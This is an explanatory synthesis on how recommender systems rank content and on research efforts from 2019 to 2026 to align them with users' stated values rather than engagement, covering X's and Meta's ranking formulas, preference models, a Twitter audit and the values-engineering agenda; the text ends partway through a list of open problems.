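# Aligning recommender systems with human values: the research agenda, its evidence and its influence

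## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually without a search query. Social networks use recommenders to fill their feeds with posts, streaming services to suggest the next video or song, and shops to suggest products. The technique goes back to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, and most recommenders still work by finding patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that".

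Recommenders choose much of what billions of people see, so researchers have asked whether they could serve human values as well as predict what people will click, watch or share. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines "values" broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This synthesis had contributors from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. Designers who want a recommender to serve values must find where in the system those values could affect what it shows, so this section first explains how the system works.

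### From billions of items to a few dozen

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. The platform starts with a pool of items and removes those that break its rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and deliberately overbroad search cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate for that user, using dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the context. The platform makes some final adjustments to the highest-scoring items and shows them in the feed.

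The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code. According to the description X (2026) released in May, two components find candidate posts for the "For You" feed. One keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It uses one neural network to turn the user's features and history into a list of numbers, and a second to turn each post into a list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to measure how well the post matches the user. The best matches become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

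X's model then uses the user's past activity to predict how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on each candidate. The May description lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and following the author. It also lists marking a post "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, which signal displeasure.

Facebook Reels works in much the same way. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model first picks roughly 10 to 100 reels. Further models then predict things like how long the user will watch a reel, whether they will finish it, and whether they will go on to another. Meta names ten of its significant predictions, two of which are negative (that the user will hide the reel, or ask to see less like it).

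### The ranking formula

A set of probabilities does not yet give an order. To get one, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the ranking formula:

score(user, item) = Σ weight × P(user takes the action on the item) + Σ weight × (other scores for the item)

The first sum covers predicted actions. The second covers everything else a platform may count, such as the credibility of a source.

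For example, a model might predict how likely a user is to click on two posts and to comment on them. Post A, an angry political post, has a 0.20 probability of a click and a 0.10 probability of a comment. Post B, a useful explainer, has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.02. The platform weights clicks at 1 and comments at 5.

- Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70
- Post B: 1 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.25

Post A ranks first, and most of its score comes from comments, which have a weight of 5. Cutting that weight to zero still leaves A ahead, by 0.20 to 0.15. A leads on both predictions, so no pair of positive weights can put B first. B can rank first only if the formula includes another term on which B does better.

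Such a term could be based on a negative action, such as marking a post "not interested". Suppose the user has a 0.03 probability of doing this for A and 0.005 for B, and the action has a weight of −20. A's score falls to 0.10 and B's to 0.15, so B now ranks above A. The platform could instead rate how informative each post is, with the same rating for every user. If A is rated 0.2 and B 0.9, any weight above about 0.64 also puts B above A. Much of the work on aligning recommenders consists of proposals for this extra term.

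The mechanism in this invented example is real. In an August 2026 post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" in people's feeds. Bier's remedy was to raise the weight on replies when the post comes from a friend.

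The weights multiply probabilities, though people often think they multiply counts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the code X released in August 2026, found a weight of 0.5 on likes and −234 on reports. The −234 multiplies the estimated chance that this particular viewer will report the post. That chance is usually tiny, and rare actions need large weights to have much effect. If the chance is one in a thousand, it takes 0.234 off the score. Some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula does not count the reports a post has received.

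The models learn the probabilities from data, but people set the weights, and there is no agreed method for choosing them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explain why. A platform might want the weights that bring the most users back over the long run. Finding them by experiment takes many large, long tests, and in practice a company can try only a small part of the range. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they are biased by unobserved differences between users, and this bias is hard to remove.

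The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms also change the weights often. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* recorded X's weight on "not interested" changing from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 late that year, in four steps. Platforms also change which predictions they use. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not use a prediction of whether a user would pause over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute considered this a point in the formula's favour, because people pause over things they would never choose to share. X's 2026 list includes that prediction.

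The structure of the formula is well documented across companies, but any single weight is best read as a snapshot. Sol Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the 2023 release as apparently a highly redacted and incomplete part of the code. The August 2026 release went much further and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot readers objected that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Mick also found that at least one switch inside the ranking is missing from the public version.

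### Adjustments after the sum

X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent and lets the company reuse them, but the scores don't reflect repetition, so eight good posts by one author would all score well. Because variety depends on the whole list, the software has to deal with it after scoring.

In JOPR's reading, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. The software then selects 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 fill the gaps left when a final filter, which runs after the ranking, removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

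These adjustments can change which post ranks first. Suppose that post A comes from a stranger and post B from a friend, meaning that B's author and the user follow each other. JOPR found that X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for original posts by such friends. With that weight on comments, B scores 0.15 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.55, which is still below A's 0.70. The discount on strangers' posts then cuts A's score to 0.525, so B ranks first without anyone at the company having to judge which post is better.

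Most recommenders in use are "myopic", as Stray and colleagues put it, and no adjustment of this kind changes that. They rank items by the user's predicted response to the next few, without considering the effects that a month of such items might have. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns to plan a sequence of actions towards a later reward, could in principle take longer-term effects into account. At the time of their synthesis, companies had used it largely to increase engagement over longer periods.

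### What a platform can measure

Anything that enters the formula must first be expressed as a number. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available numbers into six kinds. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants representing seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform.

| Kind of metric | What it records | Examples |
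|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, time spent watching |
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Quality score | A score for an item, regardless of who views it | Informativeness, toxicity, likelihood of being spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
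| User-level survey | A user's answer about overall experience, attitudes or well-being | Satisfaction with the platform, experience of bullying in the past week |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

The line between engagement and controls is partly a matter of convention. Cunningham and colleagues class a "like" as engagement rather than a control because other users can see it and it does not directly change the feed. Blocking is a control, but X also predicts who will block whom and uses that prediction in its ranking formula, so a block both changes the user's own feed and supplies data for ranking everyone else's.

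Some of the six kinds are far more plentiful than others. Users produce behavioural signals just by using the product, and these outnumber every other kind by many orders of magnitude. Surveys reach a small fraction of users, and quality scores often depend on paid raters, who are expensive. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than "follow". This largely explains why engagement is at the core of most recommenders. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, in the normal course of using a platform, that people *think* correlates with value to someone. By that definition engagement is a proxy for value, and showing that it is a poor proxy requires separate evidence.

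### Four meanings of "optimise"

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company pursues objectives. Because of these different levels, critics who say that a platform "maximises engagement", as they often do, and companies that often deny it can both be right.

Company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily active users, are at the top of the hierarchy. Team goals come next and are typically set for six to twelve months. To see whether a team has met its goal, the company compares ordinary users with a "holdout" group that never received the team's new features. Launch tests are the next level down. They usually run for one or two weeks and help the company decide whether to release a single change. The terms in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click, are at the bottom.

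A metric that works at one level may be useless at another. Retention is a common company goal, but it cannot be an ordinary term in the formula, because it describes a user over weeks and the formula scores one item at a time. The company has to pursue it indirectly, by choosing terms and weights that it believes will bring people back. Similarly, a user-level survey about well-being might serve as a team goal, but its answers don't apply to any single post. An item-level survey is about a single post, so a model can learn to predict the answers, and the prediction can be a term in the formula.

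The levels can also conflict. Demoting clickbait may reduce clicks during a two-week launch test, and if clicks decide the launch, the company will reject the change, even if its stated goal is retention and the change would have improved retention over a year. A company can therefore sincerely adopt a value as a goal without that value ever affecting what the feed shows.

### Whose values?

Stray and colleagues use the word "stakeholders" for everyone a recommender's design affects, most obviously its users. Creators and sellers depend on the exposure a feed gives them, and a music service that never plays its less popular artists may lose those artists. The platform is also a stakeholder, since a recommender has to be useful to its operator, though not always for profit. So are people who never open the app, because a recommender can send crowds to a formerly obscure place or encourage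 purchases whose environmental harm falls on others.

These groups often want different things, and the formula treats them differently. Every prediction in X's weighted sum is about what the viewer will do. The creator's interests enter through separate rules, such as those in X's code that help some little-seen posts from small accounts. The formula leaves out the interests of people outside the platform unless the company adds a term for them.

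A formula without engagement needs another term in its place, or the software has nothing to sort by. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false news does not determine which true stories a news recommender should show. Avoiding bad outcomes still requires a definition of good ones that is precise enough to compute for every item and every user. The research agenda of 2021 to 2024 developed around the question of what the formula should reward instead of engagement.

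## Why do clicks misstate what people value?

A platform that ranks by engagement uses what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a "revealed preference", and a want that people report when asked a "stated preference". There is a theoretical reason to expect the two to differ, and researchers have since measured the difference on Twitter.

### Two selves with one account

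*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. The user sees one item at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 will control part of the visit.

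The model has four main quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

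A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each new item appeals to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

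expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit of a visit is negative, the user stays away, so the session's length and value are both zero. Moreishness, the pull to keep consuming, makes sessions longer but less valuable.

For example, let W be 1, v̄ be 1.5 and q be 0.9, and let the platform change only p:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
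| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform measured only session length, it would appear to be improving steadily until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts users to keep going) varies, sessions are always longest when the user gains nothing from the visit. They see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

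Users can also benefit from longer sessions. Suppose p stays at zero and the platform finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93. Sessions again grow from 10 items to 14, but the benefit rises from 5 to 7 instead of falling to 1. The platform can't tell from session length which of these has happened.

In practice, moreishness and value often rise together, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If each item's value in the example rises with moreishness, as v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Engagement is a good guide to benefit only up to the turning point, and the platform doesn't know where that is.

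The platform in this model aims only to make users better off, and it still fails. If the model is right, removing advertising would not solve the problem by itself. But the model contains no data, so it can't show how often real platforms are past the turning point. It also assumes that people's preferences are fixed, although a recommender might change them, and that the reflective self is the one that counts. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is worth having, whatever the viewer thinks of it afterwards, will reject the model's measure of benefit and therefore its conclusion.

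### Estimating something nobody can observe

If session length can't separate the two cases, a platform needs some other source of information. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) borrowed an approach social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality or quality of life. They treated whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and clicks, replies and likes as evidence about it. A recommender would then rank each item by the probability that the user values it, given everything the user did with it. That probability could replace the weights companies otherwise set by hand.

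The method needs one strong signal, called an "anchor", whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. Twitter let users press "See less often" on a notification, and the three researchers assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. They warned against using likes as the anchor, because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

Few people press such a button, but the presses help to interpret users' other behavior. As a simplified example, suppose users press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of those they value. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they retweet, then a quarter of the retweeted notifications were unwanted (0.5 divided by 2).

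This calculation fails if something besides value affects whether people press the button. People often open a notification to find out what it is, and only then press "See less often". If they press it on 3% of the notifications they click, the same calculation implies that 150% of those notifications are unwanted. A similar problem arose with Twitter's data. The simplest version of the model, which assumed that behaviours were unrelated once value was known, gave a clicked notification a −1.19 probability of being valued. The results became sensible only when the researchers let clicking and opening affect the chance of pressing the button.

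They fitted the final version to three days of interactions with Twitter's automated notifications. It started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. A click raised the probability to 65%, a reply to 93%, a like to 95% and a retweet to 96%. It also captured combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen (91%), but much weaker evidence if the user had clicked it inside the app (64%), because they were already there.

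The order of these numbers is more trustworthy than their size. To fit the model, the researchers had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They mainly checked whether the order looked reasonable, and did not compare the estimates with survey answers, though they recommended doing so. The figure for replies is also questionable because, as the researchers note, people sometimes reply because a post has made them angry. This method treats someone who replies in anger and never presses the button much like someone who enjoyed the exchange.

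### The Twitter audit

Researchers can find out directly whether people want what a feed shows them by asking about each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this without Twitter's help in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who could each take part up to four times and together completed the study 1,730 times. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow but not what the algorithm chose for them.

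Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the tweet was political. If it was, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

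The supplement to the preprint, which Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title, gives the plain percentages:

| | Chronological | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the opposing side | 37% | 44% |
| Political tweets the reader wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets the reader did not want | 16% | 22% |
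| All tweets the reader wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets the reader did not want | 13% | 13% |

Across all tweets, the engagement feed raised the anger that authors expressed by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of a measure across people). It raised hostility to the opposing side by 0.24 SD and made readers feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 SD. The researchers had expected the feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring people back, but readers felt more of all four emotions.

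The last four rows of the table bear most directly on clicks. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet overall, people said they wanted the tweets this ranking chose only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD). The ranking did worst on political tweets, where people wanted its choices less than the chronological ones (−0.18 SD).

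Some of the difference may have little to do with engagement. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The chronological baseline is also slanted towards news organisations, because they post constantly. Reuters and the New York Times were the most common accounts in it, and a feed full of news agency headlines is likely to be calmer than most. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

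### What changed when people got what they asked for

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They did not preregister this analysis.

Compared with the chronological feed, the new feed raised expressed anger by 0.11 SD, while Twitter's ranking raised it by 0.47 SD. Hostility to the opposing side rose by 0.05 SD with the new feed and 0.24 SD with Twitter's ranking. Readers' own happiness rose by 0.44 SD with the new feed and 0.12 SD with Twitter's ranking.

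As a side effect, the feed became more one-sided. It was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side hardly changed, making up 33% of political tweets compared with 34% in Twitter's feed. How readers felt about either side after reading did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, had doubled the share of right-leaning political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8% to 16%.

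A small change removed most of this side effect. The researchers took half a point off any tweet that was hostile to the opposing side. This penalty was too small to rank a tweet the reader was indifferent to above one the reader wanted, so in effect it only broke ties. Readers still got as many of the tweets they wanted, and attacks on their opponents fell from 33% to 17% of political tweets. Ties were common because people had said yes to nearly two thirds of the tweets. Within that large group, the designers could pursue a second aim while barely affecting the first.

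These simulations used a very small pool of tweets. Engagement ranking had picked half of them, and that half may have included few civil posts from the other side. A platform could search a far larger pool, but it would have to predict people's answers, which the researchers already had. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of feed ranking on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

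### "Bad for the world"

Facebook had seen signs of a similar gap in its own surveys. In *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), the company announced that it would lower a viral post in people's feeds if a significant number of those surveyed said they would rather see other posts. It gave the example of a hoax that spreads widely even though most people, when asked, say they would prefer to see something else.

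Facebook later asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be ones that users considered bad for the world, according to a November 2020 New York Times report quoted by The Information. The finding alarmed some employees, and a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoted those posts. Early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable content. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020) quotes an internal memo that described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that people opened Facebook less often.

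These accounts give no percentages, so the size of the gap is unknown. Facebook's question also differs from the one in the Twitter audit, because a person can enjoy a post, want more like it, and still think it is bad for the world. Kleinberg and colleagues' model concerns a conflict within one person, between impulse and reflection, while Facebook's question adds a possible conflict between what people want for themselves and what they think is good for everyone. A platform that ranked posts perfectly by what each user wanted to see could still do badly on Facebook's question. The attacks on opponents that remained in the stated-preference feed may be an example of posts that people want to see but consider bad for the world.

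### Are clicks more honest than answers?

The main objection to this evidence is that a click takes time and attention, while a survey answer takes almost no effort and lets people describe themselves as they would like to be. For this reason, economists have often given priority to revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, over stated ones. Stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. On this view, someone who asks for less outrage but reads every outrageous post shows their real preference by what they read.

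However, the answers in the Twitter audit don't look much like attempts to make a good impression. People trying to appear fair-minded would presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents and asked to hear from the other side, but the respondents did roughly the opposite. Perhaps they wanted to look like loyal partisans instead, but if the objection covers that motive too, it can explain any answer.

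It also treats all behaviour as if it reflected the same values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of behaviour with the values that 715 American users of X reported in autumn 2024. The values came from a standard list of 19, including caring, tradition and achievement, and a language model judged which of them each post expressed. The study then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by their feed or behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

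The accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The content that X's algorithm amplified from those accounts had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.15). Reposts (0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans) and likes (0.25 and 0.22) also matched stated values. Because stated values predict whom people follow and what they repost, the results suggest that they are more than empty self-description. Replies showed almost no correlation with stated values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet in the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

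This reply to the objection is good but incomplete. Follows and reposts are public, so people may also use them to look good. The evidence on individual behaviour is also limited to 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it turned slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue with posts they dislike, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they have not tested this causally.

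Clicks may be accurate evidence, but of something narrower than the objection assumes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when a user moves on to the next item, this shows that the last one appealed to system 1, but it is little evidence of whether the user is glad to have spent the evening that way. The case against clicks also doesn't require platforms to ignore them. The Twitter audit found behaviour a tolerable guide outside politics, and many platforms already combine it with predicted survey answers.

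## What did the agenda of 2021 to 2024 ask for?

Part of the agenda began as advice on how to do the most good. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to help others as efficiently as possible. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve. Vendrov and Nixon argued that it should be applied to recommenders because people spend so much time with them, and because the work would be practice for the far more capable AI that alignment researchers worry about.

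### Recommenders as practice

Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to follow what users would choose with more information and more time to think. One example was a monthly summary of how a user had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user would set an ideal division, and the recommender would steer towards it.

They thought recommenders share several problems with more advanced AI. Both need large amounts of good human feedback, which is scarce. Both also have to withstand attack, and intelligence agencies and companies already try to game recommenders. A researcher working on a deployed recommender would also learn quickly whether a method worked on real people, while much alignment research at the time used toy environments. But success might lead people to trust AI too much, and a company could use the same methods that reduce anger in a feed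 to increase it.

To estimate the direct benefit, Vendrov and Nixon started with the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, a little over 2.1 billion hours a day. They rounded this to 2.4 billion, equivalent to 100 million people using the platforms around the clock. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life every year. They chose 1% because it seemed conservative, and they thought the result could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

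Their estimate of the indirect benefit was even more of a guess. It assumed that solving recommender alignment would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem of aligning advanced AI. On a scoring system from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the indirect benefit scored 23 to 26 points and the direct benefit 20 to 23, compared with 20 for climate change and 27 for risks from AI. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

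They also based their plan on the expectation that companies would invest heavily once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable, much as Google had invested in image recognition after outside researchers made a breakthrough. By their median estimate, a field of 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring that moment three years closer. They gave a 30% chance that errors in their picture of the world would badly undermine the analysis.

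### What commenters objected to

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, checked the evidence of harm in Vendrov and Nixon's post and found very little. Of the four links, two went to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that didn't single out recommenders. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence was weak and speculative but maintaining that their main argument did not depend on it.

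Shah thought it mattered more than that, because without a specific problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a change to a recommender will do more good than harm. For example, a platform might train a model on people's considered judgements of what they had watched. The model could make serious mistakes on unfamiliar content, or people might, on reflection, reject everything that was merely fun and end up with a service they no longer enjoyed. Shah added that anyone whose real concern was advanced AI should work on that directly. In a separate note, Shah reported that people who had studied recommenders in depth saw different problems from the addiction and "filter bubbles" that most critics had in mind.

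A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender did not know what "aligned" meant in practice or how anyone would measure it. The commenter argued that because Netflix sells subscriptions, it should already be aligned with what people want, unless people spend their money on things they don't want. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests a partial answer. In the model, people keep using a service as long as it is better than nothing, so a subscription shows that the service has some value to the customer, but not that its recommendations are as good as they could be.

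Another commenter said the problem was political, because the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended. This is a fundamental objection to the plan. Research can give companies a good measure of value if they lack one, but the measure won't change the feed if they have little reason to use it.

### Values engineering

Vendrov and Nixon next contributed to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed cases in which companies had changed large recommenders to serve some value. Their co-authors were Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the only three named on a 2020 version. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, Vendrov and Nixon's employer, which it does not name, had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions.

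The cases followed a common pattern, which the paper calls "values engineering". Designers first identify a concern and name it. They then "operationalise" it, which means finding a repeatable way to detect it, usually by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled. Finally, they adjust the recommender to show users more or less of whatever the classifier detects.

Clickbait is an example. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely people were to click on them, which favoured exciting headlines on poor articles. Designers first tried simple behavioural measures. Yahoo and Facebook, for example, measured how long a person spent on a page before returning to the feed. These measures missed much of what people mean by clickbait, so Facebook, the news app Flipboard and others trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues judged the classifiers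 more effective because they used more human feedback and a more flexible model, but gave no figures for the improvement.

For the third step, a company can put the classifier's output into the ranking formula as a quality score. Suppose a misleading headline has a 0.30 chance of a click and an accurate one has a 0.20 chance, and the classifier rates them 0.9 and 0.1 for clickbait. With a weight of 1 on clicks and −0.2 on clickbait, the scores are:

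- Misleading headline: 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.12
- Accurate headline: 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

The accurate headline now ranks first, as it would with any penalty larger than 0.125. The people who labelled the headlines decided what counts as clickbait, but not how many clicks the company should give up to avoid it.

A company can also make the adjustment by adding the concern to its models' training objectives, or by tracking how common clickbait is and favouring product changes that reduce it.

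The same steps can promote something good. Spotify called a playlist "fair" if it contained artists at different levels of popularity, which is easy to compute. The second step is harder for other concepts. Someone may have to find and speak to a witness to check whether a video is genuine, so Facebook mostly used its models to find copies of items that people had already debunked, or sources with a poor record.

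### Why the 2021 paper wanted something else

Stray and colleagues had two main complaints about values engineering. The first was that it is reactive. Companies deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and each fix takes months or years of research, labelling and training. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. A company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive. Stray and colleagues doubted that such a process could ever serve billions of people in millions of communities.

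The second complaint was that problems are identified by designers, who notice the ones that affect them and the people they know, and judge them by their own moral views. This is a plausible inference from how the process works, but the paper gives no example of a concern that companies missed for this reason.

Shah's objection partly supports values engineering, because a team can more easily tell whether it has reduced a known problem, such as clickbait, than whether it has served human values in general.

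The paper proposed four directions for research, drawing on work in AI alignment:

- Better measures. Governments already use surveys and statistics to track well-being, and the engineering body IEEE has collected those most relevant to AI into a standard.
- Participation. Users and other stakeholders would help to design a recommender from the start, and would have good ways to raise new issues.
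- Interactive value learning. The recommender would learn what users want through a continuing exchange with them, and users would directly control how it acted on their values.
- Informed, deliberative judgement. Designers would give more weight to what people think after reflection than to their immediate reactions.

The first direction is the easiest to start, but most well-being measures are user-level surveys, which are better suited to testing a whole product than to ranking posts. The IEEE standard, as described in Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* (2021), recommends measuring users' well-being before and after a change and comparing the difference with that in a group of non-users. This comparison is weaker than a randomised test because non-users may differ from users in many other ways.

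The third direction came from the observation that search engines and shops, where people state what they are looking for, cause fewer of these problems than endless feeds and autoplay. One technique the paper suggested, inverse reward design, treats the objective a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted, so the software does not have to pursue it literally in situations the designer never considered.

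The fourth direction resembles Vendrov and Nixon's monthly summary. A platform would show users what it had recommended over the past month, ask them to reflect on it, and then have them rate how well it matched their goals. According to the paper, many people report watching more television than they later endorse. Shah's worry about people who reject all their "mindless fun" applies here too. A single rating for a whole month also gives the software little information about which posts to change.

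### A wider group

In September 2020 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, held a workshop on the subject for 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others. Stray and Adler both worked at the Partnership at the time. The ideas it took from the discussions included that platforms should judge whole feeds as well as single items, since ten articles about the same politician make a poor feed even if each is worth reading. Another was that platforms should let outside organisations offer their own feeds, so that someone who trusts the BBC could use a ranking made by the BBC.

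The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues brought in still more people, with 21 authors on the preprint. Eight of them worked for Meta, Google, Spotify or the BBC, all of which run recommenders. By then Stray had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which led the project. A 22nd author, from Meta, joined for the version published in a computing journal in June 2024. Company staff could describe practices that few outsiders had seen, and the group focused on what commercial recommenders could use soon.

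People had asked Stray and colleagues why they wrote about "values" when harms seemed more urgent. The group replied that the difference is sometimes only one of wording, because a harm occurs when a recommender fails to act on some value. But they thought looking only at harms was too narrow. In medical ethics, doctors have a duty to do good as well as to avoid harm, and a ranking formula likewise has to reward something.

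The choice affects law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess certain risks every year and reduce any they find. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues called this approach relatively narrow because it covers only potential harms and usually takes effect after a company has built the system. Still, a regulator can more easily check whether a platform has reduced a specific harm than whether it has done enough good. The group acknowledged that even with useful measures, it is hard to say what level is acceptable.

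### Eight open problems

The synthesis includes a compilation of values, but its research agenda is a list of eight open problems:

1. Nobody has a widely accepted process for deciding which values come first, how to measure them and how to settle trade-offs.
2. Measures from social science and public policy need further work before they fit particular recommenders, such as those for news or advertising.
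3. Designers need controls that more people will use, or ways to collect feedback during normal use, such as a "respect" button.
4. Nearly all the feedback that recommenders receive is behavioural, and it probably can't reveal outcomes such as well-being.
5. Most recommenders are myopic, so staff manage longer-term outcomes by hand and only for users as a group.
6. Researchers struggle to establish what recommenders cause, for example whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more.
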